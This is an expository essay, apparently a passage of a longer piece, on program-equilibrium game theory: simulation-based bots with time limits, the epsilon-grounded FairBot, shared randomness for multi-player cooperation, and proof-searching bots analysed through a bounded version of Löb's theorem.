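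This rule makes simulation dangerous. The function that King supplied for running an opponent had no time limit, so a program that ran a slow opponent would itself be late. An author could therefore try to get rivals disqualified by making them run something slow or destructive. One entrant submitted a program that shut down the whole tournament if it detected that it was being simulated, and under the rules the program that had started the simulation was to blame. Two other entries played a fixed action and then set a 750-millisecond JavaScript timer. Their authors may have hoped to trap any program that simulated them twice, but the timer would not have delayed it, because JavaScript schedules the timer and carries on without waiting.

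King received 62 submissions. He excluded 8 before the start and removed 12 more, restarting each time, which left 42. Most of the 12 had syntax errors, and King lists none as removed for slowness alone, though he removed one "for daring to simulate" another program. The time limit probably affected what people submitted more than which programs were removed. Filan, who entered the tournament, recalls that many programs looked for a piece of text in the opponent's code that would mean "cooperate" if it stood alone. He doubts this quite makes sense as a strategy, but considers it better than nothing for a program that cannot do much computation.

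The winner simulated its opponents anyway. Its author, who went by Multicore, avoided the regress by running each opponent against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. The winner predicted the opponent's next three moves, assuming that the winner itself would defect twice. If it predicted cooperation followed by two defections, which meant the opponent would punish defection, it played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it defected. It scored 85 points, while the average in the field was 59.5. In a field of pure cooperators, each program would have scored 84.

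Multicore's program also had a default, which was to cooperate if an error occurred anywhere in its calculations. This covered crashes but not delays, since the program could not stop a simulation that ran on. An opponent that crashed when it met tit-for-tat, but ran normally in the real match, could have defected and collected T. No opponent seems to have profited from this on a large scale, which is unsurprising because Multicore submitted the program privately and nobody could read it before the tournament.

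For a sequel, Manifold announced a milder rule. A program that did not answer within a second would get 0 points for that game, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, and its opponent would get 3 whatever it had played. King also replaced the simulation function with one that took a time limit and returned "null" if the limit expired, so that programs could fall back on a default. Multicore tested the new function and found that, at least on the computer used, its overhead was large enough that it regularly timed out on simple programs even with a limit of 200 milliseconds.

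The next table compares three rules using the standard payoffs, with the silent program's payoff first.

| Rule for a silent program | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as defecting | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| "Other" (2013) | 2, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Manifold's sequel | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |

If timing out counts as defecting, an author who means to defect loses nothing by writing a program that never answers. Mennen's rule makes timing out worse than defecting, without rewarding the opponent. The rule in the sequel punishes timing out at least as heavily, but it gives the opponent a payoff of 3, more than mutual cooperation would give. This gives even an author who would otherwise cooperate a reason to write slow code, if it will make the other program miss the deadline. The rule also encourages simulators to set their own strict limits, and once they do, their default actions matter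 again.

Recent contests with language models mostly avoid this problem. When Glass opened the sharing game to outside entries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the written strategies and made the decisions, so the strategies contained no loops that could run forever. Someone in the discussion suggested using programs instead. The reply was that programs had proved unworkable, because it is too hard to write one that can analyse another program complex enough to do its own analysis.

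### What theorists do with programs that do not halt

A theorist can avoid the problem by assuming that every program halts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program as something that takes the opponent's source code and returns an action, which excludes programs that never return. The assumption needs some justification, though, because no general procedure can check whether an arbitrary program halts.

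Tennenholtz's ban on loops provides that support and rules out stalling forever, but it makes simulation difficult. A commenter on Mennen's post raised the same objection to a milder restriction, which would have allowed only primitive recursion (roughly, loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin). Programs in such a language always halt, but none of them can run every other program in the language to the end. They can still run an opponent for a fixed number of steps, so the restriction encourages authors to write programs with a step limit and a default action.

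Duclaux and colleagues place the condition on pairs of programs. Their game has a set of admissible programs, and a function assigns each program an action against every program in the set, including itself. The set must include the constant programs, which ignore their input and always play the same action. A copier without a time limit halts against all of these but not against itself, so it cannot belong to the set, whereas a copier with a time limit and a default action can. Since every admissible program returns an action, the game needs no rule for programs that never answer, and programmers have to supply any defaults their programs need.

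Cooper and colleagues let players submit programs that may not halt, but leave the payoffs undefined when the programs do not halt against each other. When checking whether a player could do better by switching programs, they consider only replacements that halt against the opponent with probability 1, so a player cannot upset an equilibrium by failing to halt. This convention suits programs such as the ε-grounded FairBot, which halts with probability 1 against a copy of itself. For more general programs, they add restrictions to rule out strategic failures to halt.

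None of these conventions penalizes a program for being slow, provided it eventually halts. Suppose A simulates its opponent with no limit and copies the result. In the theory of Cooper and colleagues, a slow cooperator earns 2 against A and a slow defector earns 0, the same as fast ones, so the opponent's best reply is to cooperate. With a deadline and the payoffs of Manifold's sequel, an opponent that answers just in time makes A late and earns 3, whether it cooperates or defects. With Mennen's payoffs instead, such an opponent earns at most 0, and its best reply to A is again to cooperate promptly.

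## Cooperating at random before simulating

Instead of relying on a time limit to end the regress, a program that simulates its opponent can sometimes skip the simulation and simply cooperate. Oesterheld built the ε-grounded FairBot (FairBot for short in what follows) on this idea. Its author chooses a small probability ε, and the program is very short:

```
def play(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon: return C      # no simulation
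    return run(opponent, my_source)      # copy the answer
```

The idea had circulated on the forum LessWrong for some years. Before the 2013 tournament, a commenter described the same program and called it MimicBot, and in another thread someone suggested cooperating 1% of the time and otherwise running the opponent. Jessica Taylor later proposed NicerBot, which also cooperates with probability ε. Otherwise, it gets the opponent's probability of cooperating from an imaginary oracle and cooperates with that probability. FairBot doesn't need an oracle, because running the opponent once gives a C or a D with the right probabilities.

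### Why two copies halt and cooperate

Suppose that ε is 0.05 and that both players, A and B, submit this program. To find A's action, the referee runs A, which draws 0.62. This is above 0.05, so A runs a copy of B. That copy draws 0.31 and runs a copy of A, which draws 0.02 and cooperates without running anything. The copy of B therefore cooperates, and so does A. The referee then runs B with fresh random numbers. This second chain of simulations may have a different length, but it can also end only at the line that returns C.

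The chance that a chain is still going after n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Two copies of the program therefore halt with probability 1, and they cooperate whenever they halt. With no limit on running time, the program never needs a default action.

If N is the average number of program runs in a chain, then N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, because the first run counts as 1 and starts another chain of the same kind with probability 1 − ε. This gives N = 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, each player's action takes 20 runs on average, and the match takes 40.

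*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* states that only one of the two programs needs a positive ε. If B only copies and has no random step, every second run can still end the chain. Computing A's action then takes 39 runs on average instead of 20.

### How much random cooperation is safe

Any opponent cooperates with FairBot with some probability q. FairBot cooperates with probability ε without simulating the opponent, and otherwise cooperates with probability q, so its overall probability of cooperating is ε + (1 − ε)q. However complicated the opponent's code is, it affects FairBot's behaviour only through q.

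With the standard payoffs, a player gains 3 when the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating. The opponent's average payoff is therefore

3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's payoff rises with q, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. If ε is above 2/3, the opponent does best by always defecting. If ε is exactly 2/3, the opponent earns 2 for any q.

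One can find the same limit by looking only at a constant defector, which gets T when FairBot cooperates at random and P the rest of the time. Defecting is no better than mutual cooperation if εT + (1 − ε)P ≤ R, or

ε ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

Oesterheld's note uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which also give 2/3. The commenter who described MimicBot put the limit at 0.5, the formula's value for Howard's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

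Against a program that always defects, FairBot's owner loses ε(P − S) on average from the random cooperation, and the defector gains ε(T − P). With ε = 0.05, the owner gets −0.05 and the defector gets 0.15. This is a slightly unusual kind of false cooperation, since FairBot cooperates before it has tried to predict its opponent. It happens just as often against a one-line defector as against an obscure one, so a defector gains nothing by being hard to read.

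All of this assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real match. In the theory it has to, because it receives the same input, FairBot's source code, in both cases. Real programming languages can give a program more information than that. Before the 2013 tournament, one participant suggested that a program could detect a simulation by nesting function calls until the computer reported an error, which would show how many calls were already in progress. An opponent that cooperated when it detected a simulation and defected otherwise would get 3 from FairBot every time.

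### A hard limit brings the default back

Most practical settings limit the number of runs in a chain. Suppose the limit is 60 and ε is 0.05. The chance that all 60 runs draw a number above 0.05 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. In those cases the program has neither cooperated at random nor received an answer, so it plays its default.

Two copies that cooperate by default still always cooperate with each other, but if both defect by default, each defects in 4.6% of matches. The table shows the effect for several values of ε. The average number of runs is for two copies without a limit.

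| ε | Average runs per action | Unresolved after 60 runs | Payoff against a copy, default D | Payoff against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 55% | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 4.6% | 1.91 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.18% | 2.00 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.0002% | 2.00 | −0.20 |

A very small ε is a poor choice here. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 means the program gains 0.04 against a defector but loses about 1 against a copy of itself.

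The table shows no disadvantage to cooperating by default because it leaves out slow defectors, which get 3 from any FairBot that cooperates when its time runs out, whatever ε is. The random step shortens chains in which FairBot's own code keeps coming up, but it doesn't speed up an opponent that is slow for other reasons. At ε = 0.05, a defecting default reduces the slow defector's payoff to 0.15 and lowers FairBot's payoff against a copy by only 0.09, so a FairBot with a time limit has good reason to defect by default.

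Strictly speaking, however, two such copies are no longer in equilibrium. A player who switched to a program that always cooperates would get 2 instead of 1.91, since FairBot needs only one simulation to predict it. The gain is small and the switch is towards cooperation, but the other player would then do better to submit a program that always defects.

The other player's program may also be the one that defects by default. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that BudgetBot, which defects if its simulation takes more than a second, can time out against FairBot. BudgetBot makes no random draws, so only FairBot's runs, which are half the chain, can end it. If one second is enough for 60 runs, about a fifth of the chains don't end in time. Both programs therefore defect in about a fifth of their matches, and each player gets roughly 1.6 on average.

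### Is the simulation wasteful?

In their February 2026 interview, Filan objected to how much computation FairBot uses. A program that searches for proofs does a fixed amount of work to cooperate with its copy, whereas two FairBots call each other about 1/ε times. Lowering ε to limit the loss against defectors adds more calls, but they don't change the answer.

Oesterheld agreed that there is some waste but thought a program could avoid much of it by analysing the code before running it. If the analysis shows that the two programs will only call each other until one of them stops, the program can skip the calls, draw the depth of the chain at random with the right probabilities, and work out the result from there. For two FairBots, the innermost copy cooperates and every other copy repeats that answer, so the result is C at any depth. Filan suggested adding a proof search for such cases.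 Oesterheld had in mind something more modest that would recognise certain patterns without searching for proofs in general, much as a compiler does when it translates code and speeds it up where it can.

This works well for opponents whose code is easy to analyse, but less well for the opaque programs that make simulation attractive. However, simulating an opaque opponent takes a lot of computation only if it simulates FairBot in return. If the opponent never simulates anything, FairBot runs it at most once, however small ε is.

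Oesterheld also described a scheme in which the player randomly chooses a program from a list before submitting it. Program 0 always cooperates, program 1 cooperates if the opponent cooperates with program 0, program 2 cooperates if the opponent cooperates with program 1, and so on. Suppose that the player submits program 0 with probability ε and that each later program is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before it. An opponent that reads program 0 can gain 1 by defecting. But program 1 simulates this defection and defects in return, which lowers a cooperative opponent's payoff by 3. The opponent does not benefit from defecting against program 0 if 1 ≤ 3(1 − ε), so ε can again be at most 2/3. Each program on the list runs its opponent at most once, although the opponent may run other programs itself.

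### Tit for tat inside a single match

Oesterheld compares FairBot to tit for tat. The two correspond when the chain of simulations is read from the inside out. The innermost run is the first round, in which FairBot cooperates without having seen anything. Each later run copies the action from the round before. The outermost run is the last round, and only that round determines the payoffs.

Cooper and colleagues make the comparison exact for a later version of the program. They consider a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε, and show that a player's expected payoff in the program game is ε times the expected total in the repeated game. Since the repeated game lasts 1/ε rounds on average, this is the payoff per round. For example, a player who always defects against tit for tat gets 3 in the first round and 0 in every later round. With ε = 0.05, the payoff in the program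 game is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, which is what a constant defector gets from FairBot.

Random stopping matters because it leaves no sign in the opponent's input of whether another program is simulating it. Suppose that each program instead received a counter that started at 60 and fell by 1 with each simulation, as in some depth-limiting schemes. An opponent could defect at 60 and cooperate at every lower number. A copier starting at 60 would simulate the opponent at 59 and copy its cooperation, while the opponent, also starting at 60, would defect and get 3. The same problem arises in repeated games when everybody knows which round is the last.

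Oesterheld generalised the method to other two-player games and other strategies. The program's owner chooses what it does in the "first round" and how it reacts to the opponent's simulated action. The program is exactly as exploitable as the original strategy, where exploitability is how much more the other player can earn than the owner. The choice of strategies is rather narrow, though, because the program reacts only to the opponent's last move. Filan gives win-stay, lose-switch as an example of a strategy this excludes. A player using it repeats their own last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so they need to remember that action.

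### Forgiveness without accidents

FairBot also resembles generous tit for tat, a more forgiving version of tit for tat. According to *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat (2016)*, reciprocity keeps two players cooperating forever if they are patient enough and make no errors. But after a single accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, each copying the other's last move. Generous tit for tat breaks this cycle by cooperating after a defection with some probability g. The evolution website Frozen Evolution describes experiments in which human volunteers mostly used strategies similar to generous tit for tat or to win-stay, lose-switch.

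Per Molander (1985) worked out how generous a player should be, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1992) arrived at the same formula:

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The first term deters a player from defecting once and then cooperating again, which gains T − R immediately but loses R − S in the next round unless the other player forgives. The second term deters permanent defection and equals the limit on ε.

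FairBot responds to a simulated opponent just as generous tit for tat responds to an opponent's last move. It always cooperates if the opponent cooperates, and it cooperates with probability ε if the opponent defects. It draws the random number before it simulates, but drawing it afterwards would produce the same probabilities wherever the simulation finished. (Two copies that drew afterwards would never finish.)

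The first term also applies to FairBot, although there are no later rounds. Consider an opponent that nearly always cooperates and lowers q slightly. For each unit by which it lowers q, it gains T − R from its own extra defections and loses (1 − ε)(R − S) because FairBot cooperates less. Lowering q is unprofitable only if ε ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). With the standard payoffs both terms equal 2/3, so checking the constant defector alone gives the limit.

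With other payoffs, checking only opponents that always defect can be misleading. If T were 6 and the other payoffs stayed the same, (R − P)/(T − P) would be 1/3, but the first term would be negative, so no positive ε would support mutual cooperation. Against a FairBot with a tiny ε, an opponent would do slightly better by cooperating with probability 5/6 than by always cooperating. Two copies of FairBot would still cooperate, but either player could gain by switching to a program that occasionally defects.

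The reasons for forgiving are different, though. In a noisy repeated game, the formula gives the best level of generosity, because forgiving as often as is safe repairs the most accidents. In a program game, the opponent does what its code tells it to, so FairBot has no accidents to forgive. It cooperates at random only to make the chain of simulations end, and 2/3 is only an upper limit. A smaller ε is better, except that it increases the running time. A time limit that defaults to defection acts somewhat like noise, because it sometimes makes copies of FairBot defect when they would otherwise have cooperated, and raising ε then helps.

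A repeated game also spreads the loss from trusting a defector over many rounds. Tit for tat loses once and then defects for the rest of the game. FairBot plays only one match, in which its owner gets −1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The average loss is the same, but an owner who cannot tolerate a single loss may not be reassured by that.

### Three or more players

Cooper and colleagues show why the obvious extension to three players, cooperating with probability ε and otherwise simulating both of the others, fails. Each run starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average, which is 1.9 when ε is 0.05. Each of those starts another 1.9 on average, so the tenth level alone has more than 600 runs on average.

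Besides taking a long time, the program may never halt. Let h be the probability that it halts. It halts at once with probability ε, and otherwise it halts only if both of its simulations do, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². For ε below 1/2, the halting probability is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05 this is about 5%, so the simulations go on forever about 95% of the time.

Programs can sometimes sustain cooperation even if each simulates only one other player. In a three-player dilemma that Cooper and colleagues describe, a player who cooperates gives 1 to everybody, including themselves, and a player who defects keeps 2. Each program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates one of the other two at random and copies its action. If one player always defects, each of the others defects with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is about 90% when ε is 0.05. The defector gains 1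 but loses about 1.8 on average because the others defect more often. Defecting brings no net gain for any ε up to 1/3. The players could also form a ring, in which the first simulates the second, the second the third, and the third the first.

Copying works in that game because defection punishes everyone, so it does not matter who defected first. In another of their games, one player can punish only by taking money from one of the others and giving it to the third, so that player has to know who defected first. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 1 cannot tell from that simulation alone whether player 2 defected first or was responding to a defection by player 3.

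### Stopping together

Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by giving all programs the same random sequence. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε and uses this count to determine which round it is in. If the count is 0, the program acts without simulating any program. Otherwise it runs every program, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence. With ε = 0.05 and a sequence that begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.02, the original count is 2. Programs that receive the sequence from 0.31 onwards count 1, and those that receive it from 0.02 onwards count 0. All of them therefore stop at the same point, and no chain of simulations can be longer than the original count.

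The program then has a record of what every player did in every earlier round, so it can identify and punish the first player to defect. It could also follow win-stay, lose-switch, which the original design could not.

Even so, the number of runs grows quickly. With three players and a count of 10, computing one program's action takes 4¹⁰ runs, or about a million. Nearly all of these repeat earlier ones, because there are only three different simulations for each of the ten earlier rounds. If the programs store and reuse each result, 30 simulations are enough. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time without storage is infinite if at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2. With storage, it is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, as long as the strategy is quick to compute.

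A program could still make itself unpredictable by using private random numbers in addition to the shared ones. A simulation might then give a different action from the real run. To prevent this, the programs treat any simulated action that relies on private randomness as a special symbol, which they can punish like a defection.

With these additions and a small enough ε, programs that only run each other can support almost everything that Tennenholtz's text comparison can. The proof requires each player to get strictly more than the others could hold that player down to. Because the random sequence is shared, the proof also covers payoffs that require players to coordinate their actions by a common coin toss. The result depends on a public source of random numbers and on programs that accept a shortened sequence from whoever runs them. A 2023 scheme by DiGiovanni and Clifton, which Cooper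 and colleagues compare with their own, instead uses a shared device that detects how deeply a call is nested and signals all programs at the same depth to stop together.

### What private randomness cannot enforce

If each program has only its own random sequence, the same method still halts, and it works in many games. Cooper and colleagues prove a similar result for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs is one such game. The game with the targeted punishments is another, and its players can all cooperate in equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

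Other games need more than one simulation. In one two-player example, player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2, who then has 6 and can either keep everything or return 4. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulated program returns 4. Player 2 can then earn 2.25 dollars on average by keeping everything a quarter of the time, compared with 2 by always returning 4. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only when both return 4, player 2 no longer gains by sometimes keeping everything. Player 2's best reply is then a program that always returns 4 and simulates nobody, so running it twice does not trigger further simulations.

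In the next example, no number of simulations is enough. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all of them cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them with nothing. Two lawyers can enforce a split of 9 each, whatever the third pirate does. A single lawyer cannot stop a defector, so to punish one with lawyers, the other two pirates have to hire them at the same time.

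With shared randomness, the other two pirates can coordinate their responses because they see the same simulated history. With private randomness, each runs separate simulations. Suppose the first pirate's program uses a private random number to defect three quarters of the time, repeating the same action in every simulated round of a given run. Each of the others then sees a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what the first pirate really does, so both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate earns at least 10.75 on average, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead of hiring a lawyer, the first pirate still earns about 10.66.

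Cooper and colleagues prove that this difficulty extends beyond their own design. If programs have no shared randomness and learn about each other only by running each other, they cannot make it an equilibrium for all three pirates to cooperate. The proof assumes that no program can disrupt the others by strategically failing to halt. Programs that compare source text can make cooperation an equilibrium, because each detects a changed program with certainty. It is still unknown exactly which outcomes simulation can support when the programs' random numbers are private.

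## Proof search: why defecting by default cooperates with itself and cooperating by default does not

Critch and colleagues wrote their two proof-searching programs, DUPOC and CUPOD, so that the code of one becomes the code of the other if C and D trade places:

```
def DUPOC_k(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent(DUPOC_k) == C"): return C
    return D                                   # default

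def CUPOD_k(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent(CUPOD_k) == D"): return D
    return C                                   # default
```

The function `proof_search` has only finitely many texts of up to k characters to check, so both programs always halt.

### What soundness guarantees

If the proof system is sound, any proof that DUPOC or CUPOD finds is correct, whatever the value of k. Opponents therefore never exploit DUPOC, and CUPOD never exploits its opponents, in Critch and colleagues' terms.

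So DUPOC's owner can get 3, 2 or 0 but never −1, and CUPOD's owner can get 2, 0 or −1 but never 3. CUPOD seems nicer, and many readers expected it to reach mutual cooperation more easily.

The guarantee for DUPOC also limits what its opponents can get. An opponent gets 3 only by defecting while DUPOC cooperates, which never happens, so no opponent gets more than 2. If two copies of DUPOC cooperate, which is harder to establish, then neither player can gain by switching programs, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

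### What a larger budget changes

CUPOD can't prove that a constant defector will defect if its proofs are limited to 10 characters, but it can if the limit is a billion. A proof has to contain the statement it proves, and that statement is longer than 10 characters. A billion should be plenty, since Critch and colleagues think a hardworking undergraduate could write out the proof by hand.

The statement gets longer as k grows, because it refers to CUPOD's code, which contains the number k. But raising the budget k from 10 to a billion adds only eight digits to each mention of it, so the budget soon exceeds the length of the proof.

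DUPOC needs a large budget only to prove that an opponent cooperates. It defects against a constant defector at every k, because a false statement has no proof of any length. With large budgets, DUPOC and CUPOD therefore treat these simple opponents the same way.

### Two copies of the same program

Critch and colleagues describe three tempting ways to reason about self-play, where DUPOC has to prove its own cooperation before it can cooperate.

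Three lines of thought wrongly suggest that no short proof settles what two copies do, so that the search finds nothing and each copy plays its default. In the first, proving that one copy cooperates seems to require proving that the other finds a proof, which in turn requires proving that the first finds one, and so on without end, and no text of k characters could contain all this. The second tries to work up from smaller budgets, as one might solve a repeated game by starting from its last round, but each copy faces an opponent with the same budget, so there is no smaller case to start from. The third concludes that both outcomes are possible, because the code seems consistent with cooperation if a proof exists and with defection if none does, even though the program is deterministic and must return one action.

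Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty the question about DUPOC across several presentations. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% guessed that the search would end without a proof and the program would defect. By the same reasoning, two copies of CUPOD would cooperate.

Both predictions are wrong for large k. Critch and colleagues prove that, above some budget, DUPOC always cooperates with a copy of itself and CUPOD always defects against its copy. The table compares these results with those for constant opponents. "Small" means k is too small for the relevant proof.

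| Opponent | DUPOC, small k | DUPOC, large k | CUPOD, small k | CUPOD, large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | D, C (3, −1) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) |
| Always defects | D, D (0, 0) | D, D (0, 0) | C, D (−1, 3) | D, D (0, 0) |
| A copy of itself | D, D (0, 0) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) | D, D (0, 0) |

The common guess that each copy plays its default is right for small budgets. At k = 10, for example, no proof fits within the budget. With a larger budget, two copies of DUPOC cooperate instead of defecting, and two copies of CUPOD defect instead of cooperating. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, swapping C and D throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so both changes happen at the same values of k.

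Two copies of CUPOD with a large budget are not in equilibrium. If one player switched to a program that always cooperates, the remaining CUPOD would cooperate too, since it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. The player who switched would get 2 instead of 0.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

These results rest on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ p for "the proof system can prove p", and □p for the statement, expressed inside the system, that a proof of p exists. Löb's theorem is then:

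if ⊢ (□p → p), then ⊢ p.

The condition □p → p means "if p has a proof, then p is true". By Löb's theorem, a system can prove this condition only for statements p that it can already prove, although one might expect a trustworthy system to prove it for every p. When p is a contradiction, this gives Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

Critch and colleagues retell a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. A patient who knows this and reasons in the way Löb's theorem describes will come to believe in the cure, and it will work.

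Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, so it applies directly only to programs that can search forever. Barasz and colleagues used it to show that an unlimited version of DUPOC cooperates with itself. They and others expected the result to hold for limited searches too. But Critch recalled in a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, that he had never seen a satisfactory proof of this and had been a little suspicious. Existing theorems about proofs of limited length did not quite apply, because these programs often refer to the length of the proofs that other programs write about them.

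Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, supplied the missing result. Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and let □ₙ(p[k]) mean that p[k] has a proof of at most n characters. The bounded theorem is:

if ⊢ for all k > k₁, □_f(k)(p[k]) → p[k],

then for some number k₂, ⊢ for all k > k₂, p[k].

Suppose the system can prove, for every large k, that p[k] is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the system can prove p[k] for every large k, provided that f(k) grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k. DUPOC and CUPOD meet this condition because their limit is k.

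To apply the theorem to DUPOC, let p[k] be "DUPOC with budget k cooperates with a copy of itself". If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, the search finds it and DUPOC cooperates, which makes p[k] true. The system can prove this implication by following the code. The theorem then gives a single proof that covers every k above k₂. Substituting a particular k into this proof lengthens it by only a constant multiple of the number of digits in k. For large enough k, the resulting proof fits into k characters, so each copy finds it and cooperates.

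### Why a short proof exists

The theorem's proof shows how the programs avoid the endless series. The version below is for DUPOC playing against itself. It uses √k characters as a convenient limit, so if k is a trillion, for example, the limit is a million.

The first step is to construct a sentence Ψ that refers to itself and means: "If this sentence has a proof of at most √k characters, then DUPOC cooperates with its copy." In symbols,

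Ψ ↔ (□_√k(Ψ) → p[k]).

A standard result in logic guarantees that such sentences exist. The construction resembles the use of quotation in Howard's self-recognising program.

Next, suppose that Ψ had a proof of at most √k characters. One could extend it into a proof that DUPOC cooperates. The new proof would begin with a copy of the old one, which establishes Ψ. It would then show, inside the system, that each line of the old proof is valid. This establishes that Ψ has a proof of at most √k characters, which is the condition in Ψ, so DUPOC cooperates.

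The new proof is not much longer than the old one. Critch and colleagues assume that verifying a proof inside the system takes at most e times the proof's length, where e is a constant. The new proof then has about (1 + e)√k characters, plus bookkeeping that grows with the number of digits in k. When k is a trillion, the proof fits if e is below about a million.

The third step uses DUPOC's code. If there is a proof of cooperation at most k characters long, the search finds it and DUPOC cooperates. Together with the previous step, this shows that if Ψ has a short proof, then DUPOC cooperates. That is what Ψ means, so the argument has proved Ψ without assuming that Ψ has a proof.

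Finally, the argument so far can be written out as a proof of Ψ in the formal system. The proof is the same for every large k except where the number k appears, so its length is a constant plus a multiple of the number of digits in k. For large enough k, this is less than √k. Ψ therefore does have a short proof, and by Ψ, DUPOC cooperates.

The proof relies only on the fact that a program that checks every text of up to k characters will find a proof within that length if one exists. It does not trace either program's search step by step. Increasing k makes the search take vastly longer to run but hardly lengthens the statement of this fact.

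In 2023, Critch published a shorter argument for a related kind of program in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. It uses a lemma by James Payor, which states that if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. The whole proof fits in six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), which is true for any x.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because a proof of x can be extended using line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
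5. □(□x → x), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof through Löb's theorem takes about 18 lines by Critch's count. Payor's lemma needs no self-referential sentence, but the programs must use a more complicated condition, under which each member of a group cooperates if it can prove "if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". In a comment, Critch sketched a possible version with limits on proof length, but had not yet calculated the lengths precisely.

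### How the search keeps the default from running

The same argument applies to CUPOD, with D in place of C. CUPOD searches for a proof that CUPOD defects against its copy. If it finds one, it defects, and the statement is true. The theorem guarantees that the proof exists, so both copies find it and defect.

In self-play, then, the statement each program searches for is true because the programs find a proof of it, and with a large budget neither program reaches its default line. A program that cooperates by default first searches for a reason to defect. Its author may hope that two copies will cooperate when neither can predict the other, but against a copy the search succeeds, and both defect.

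One can't use Löb's theorem to prove that two copies of DUPOC defect, because a proof that they defect would not cause them to do so. DUPOC looks only for a proof of cooperation, and it defects only when that search fails. Its code therefore implies that it cooperates if there is a short proof of cooperation, but not that it defects if there is a short proof of defection. Barasz and colleagues describe this as what breaks the symmetry between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

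With proof search and a large budget, two programs that cooperate by default get 0 each, and two that defect by default get 2 each. Simulation with a time limit produces the opposite pattern, because two identical copiers that time out both play their default. A simulation has to run the other program's steps, including any nested simulation, whereas a proof can establish what a search leads to without running the search. The online essay *acausal normalcy* similarly notes that nested arguments avoid the overflow that nested simulations run into.

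A proof search can keep a program from ever using its cooperative default. Critch and colleagues defined DIMCID, a variant of CUPOD that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and otherwise cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large budget, DIMCID defects against every program, even though its rule seems to be a reasonable precaution against exploitation. Critch and colleagues had stated that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates.

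DIMCID defects against every opponent because logicians count "if X, then Y" as true whenever X is false. If DIMCID defects, then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true whatever the opponent does. A short proof that DIMCID defects can therefore be extended to a proof of that statement. DIMCID searches for such a proof and defects if it finds one, and the bounded theorem implies that one exists. Critch had already found the same behaviour in another program, IndignationBot.

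The corresponding program with a defecting default, CIMCIC, works much better. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and otherwise defects. For large k, two copies cooperate with each other, and CIMCIC also cooperates with DUPOC. Like DUPOC, it never cooperates with a defector. It cooperates only if it has proved that its cooperation implies its opponent's, so whenever it cooperates, its opponent does too.

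### Cooperating with a given probability

Critch and colleagues also considered a randomized version of DUPOC. It has a second parameter, q, and searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. Otherwise it defects.

As before, the bounded theorem applies, because a copy that finds a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q will itself cooperate with probability q. For large k, each copy finds the proof. Each then defects with probability 1 − q, so at least one defects with probability at most 2(1 − q), and both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. If the random draws are independent, both cooperate with probability q².

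With q = 0.9, for example, the probability of mutual cooperation is at least 80%, and it is 81% if the draws are independent. At the standard payoffs, each player's expected payoff is 3 times the other's probability of cooperating minus their own, which gives 1.8 whether or not the draws are independent. For q below a half, the bound 2q − 1 is negative and therefore uninformative.

The program must cooperate at least as often as it requires its opponent to. Suppose it required a proof that its opponent cooperates at least 90% of the time, but cooperated only 80% of the time when it found one. In self-play, if such a proof existed, both copies would cooperate only 80% of the time and the proven statement would be false, which is impossible in a sound proof system. So no proof would exist, and both copies would always defect.

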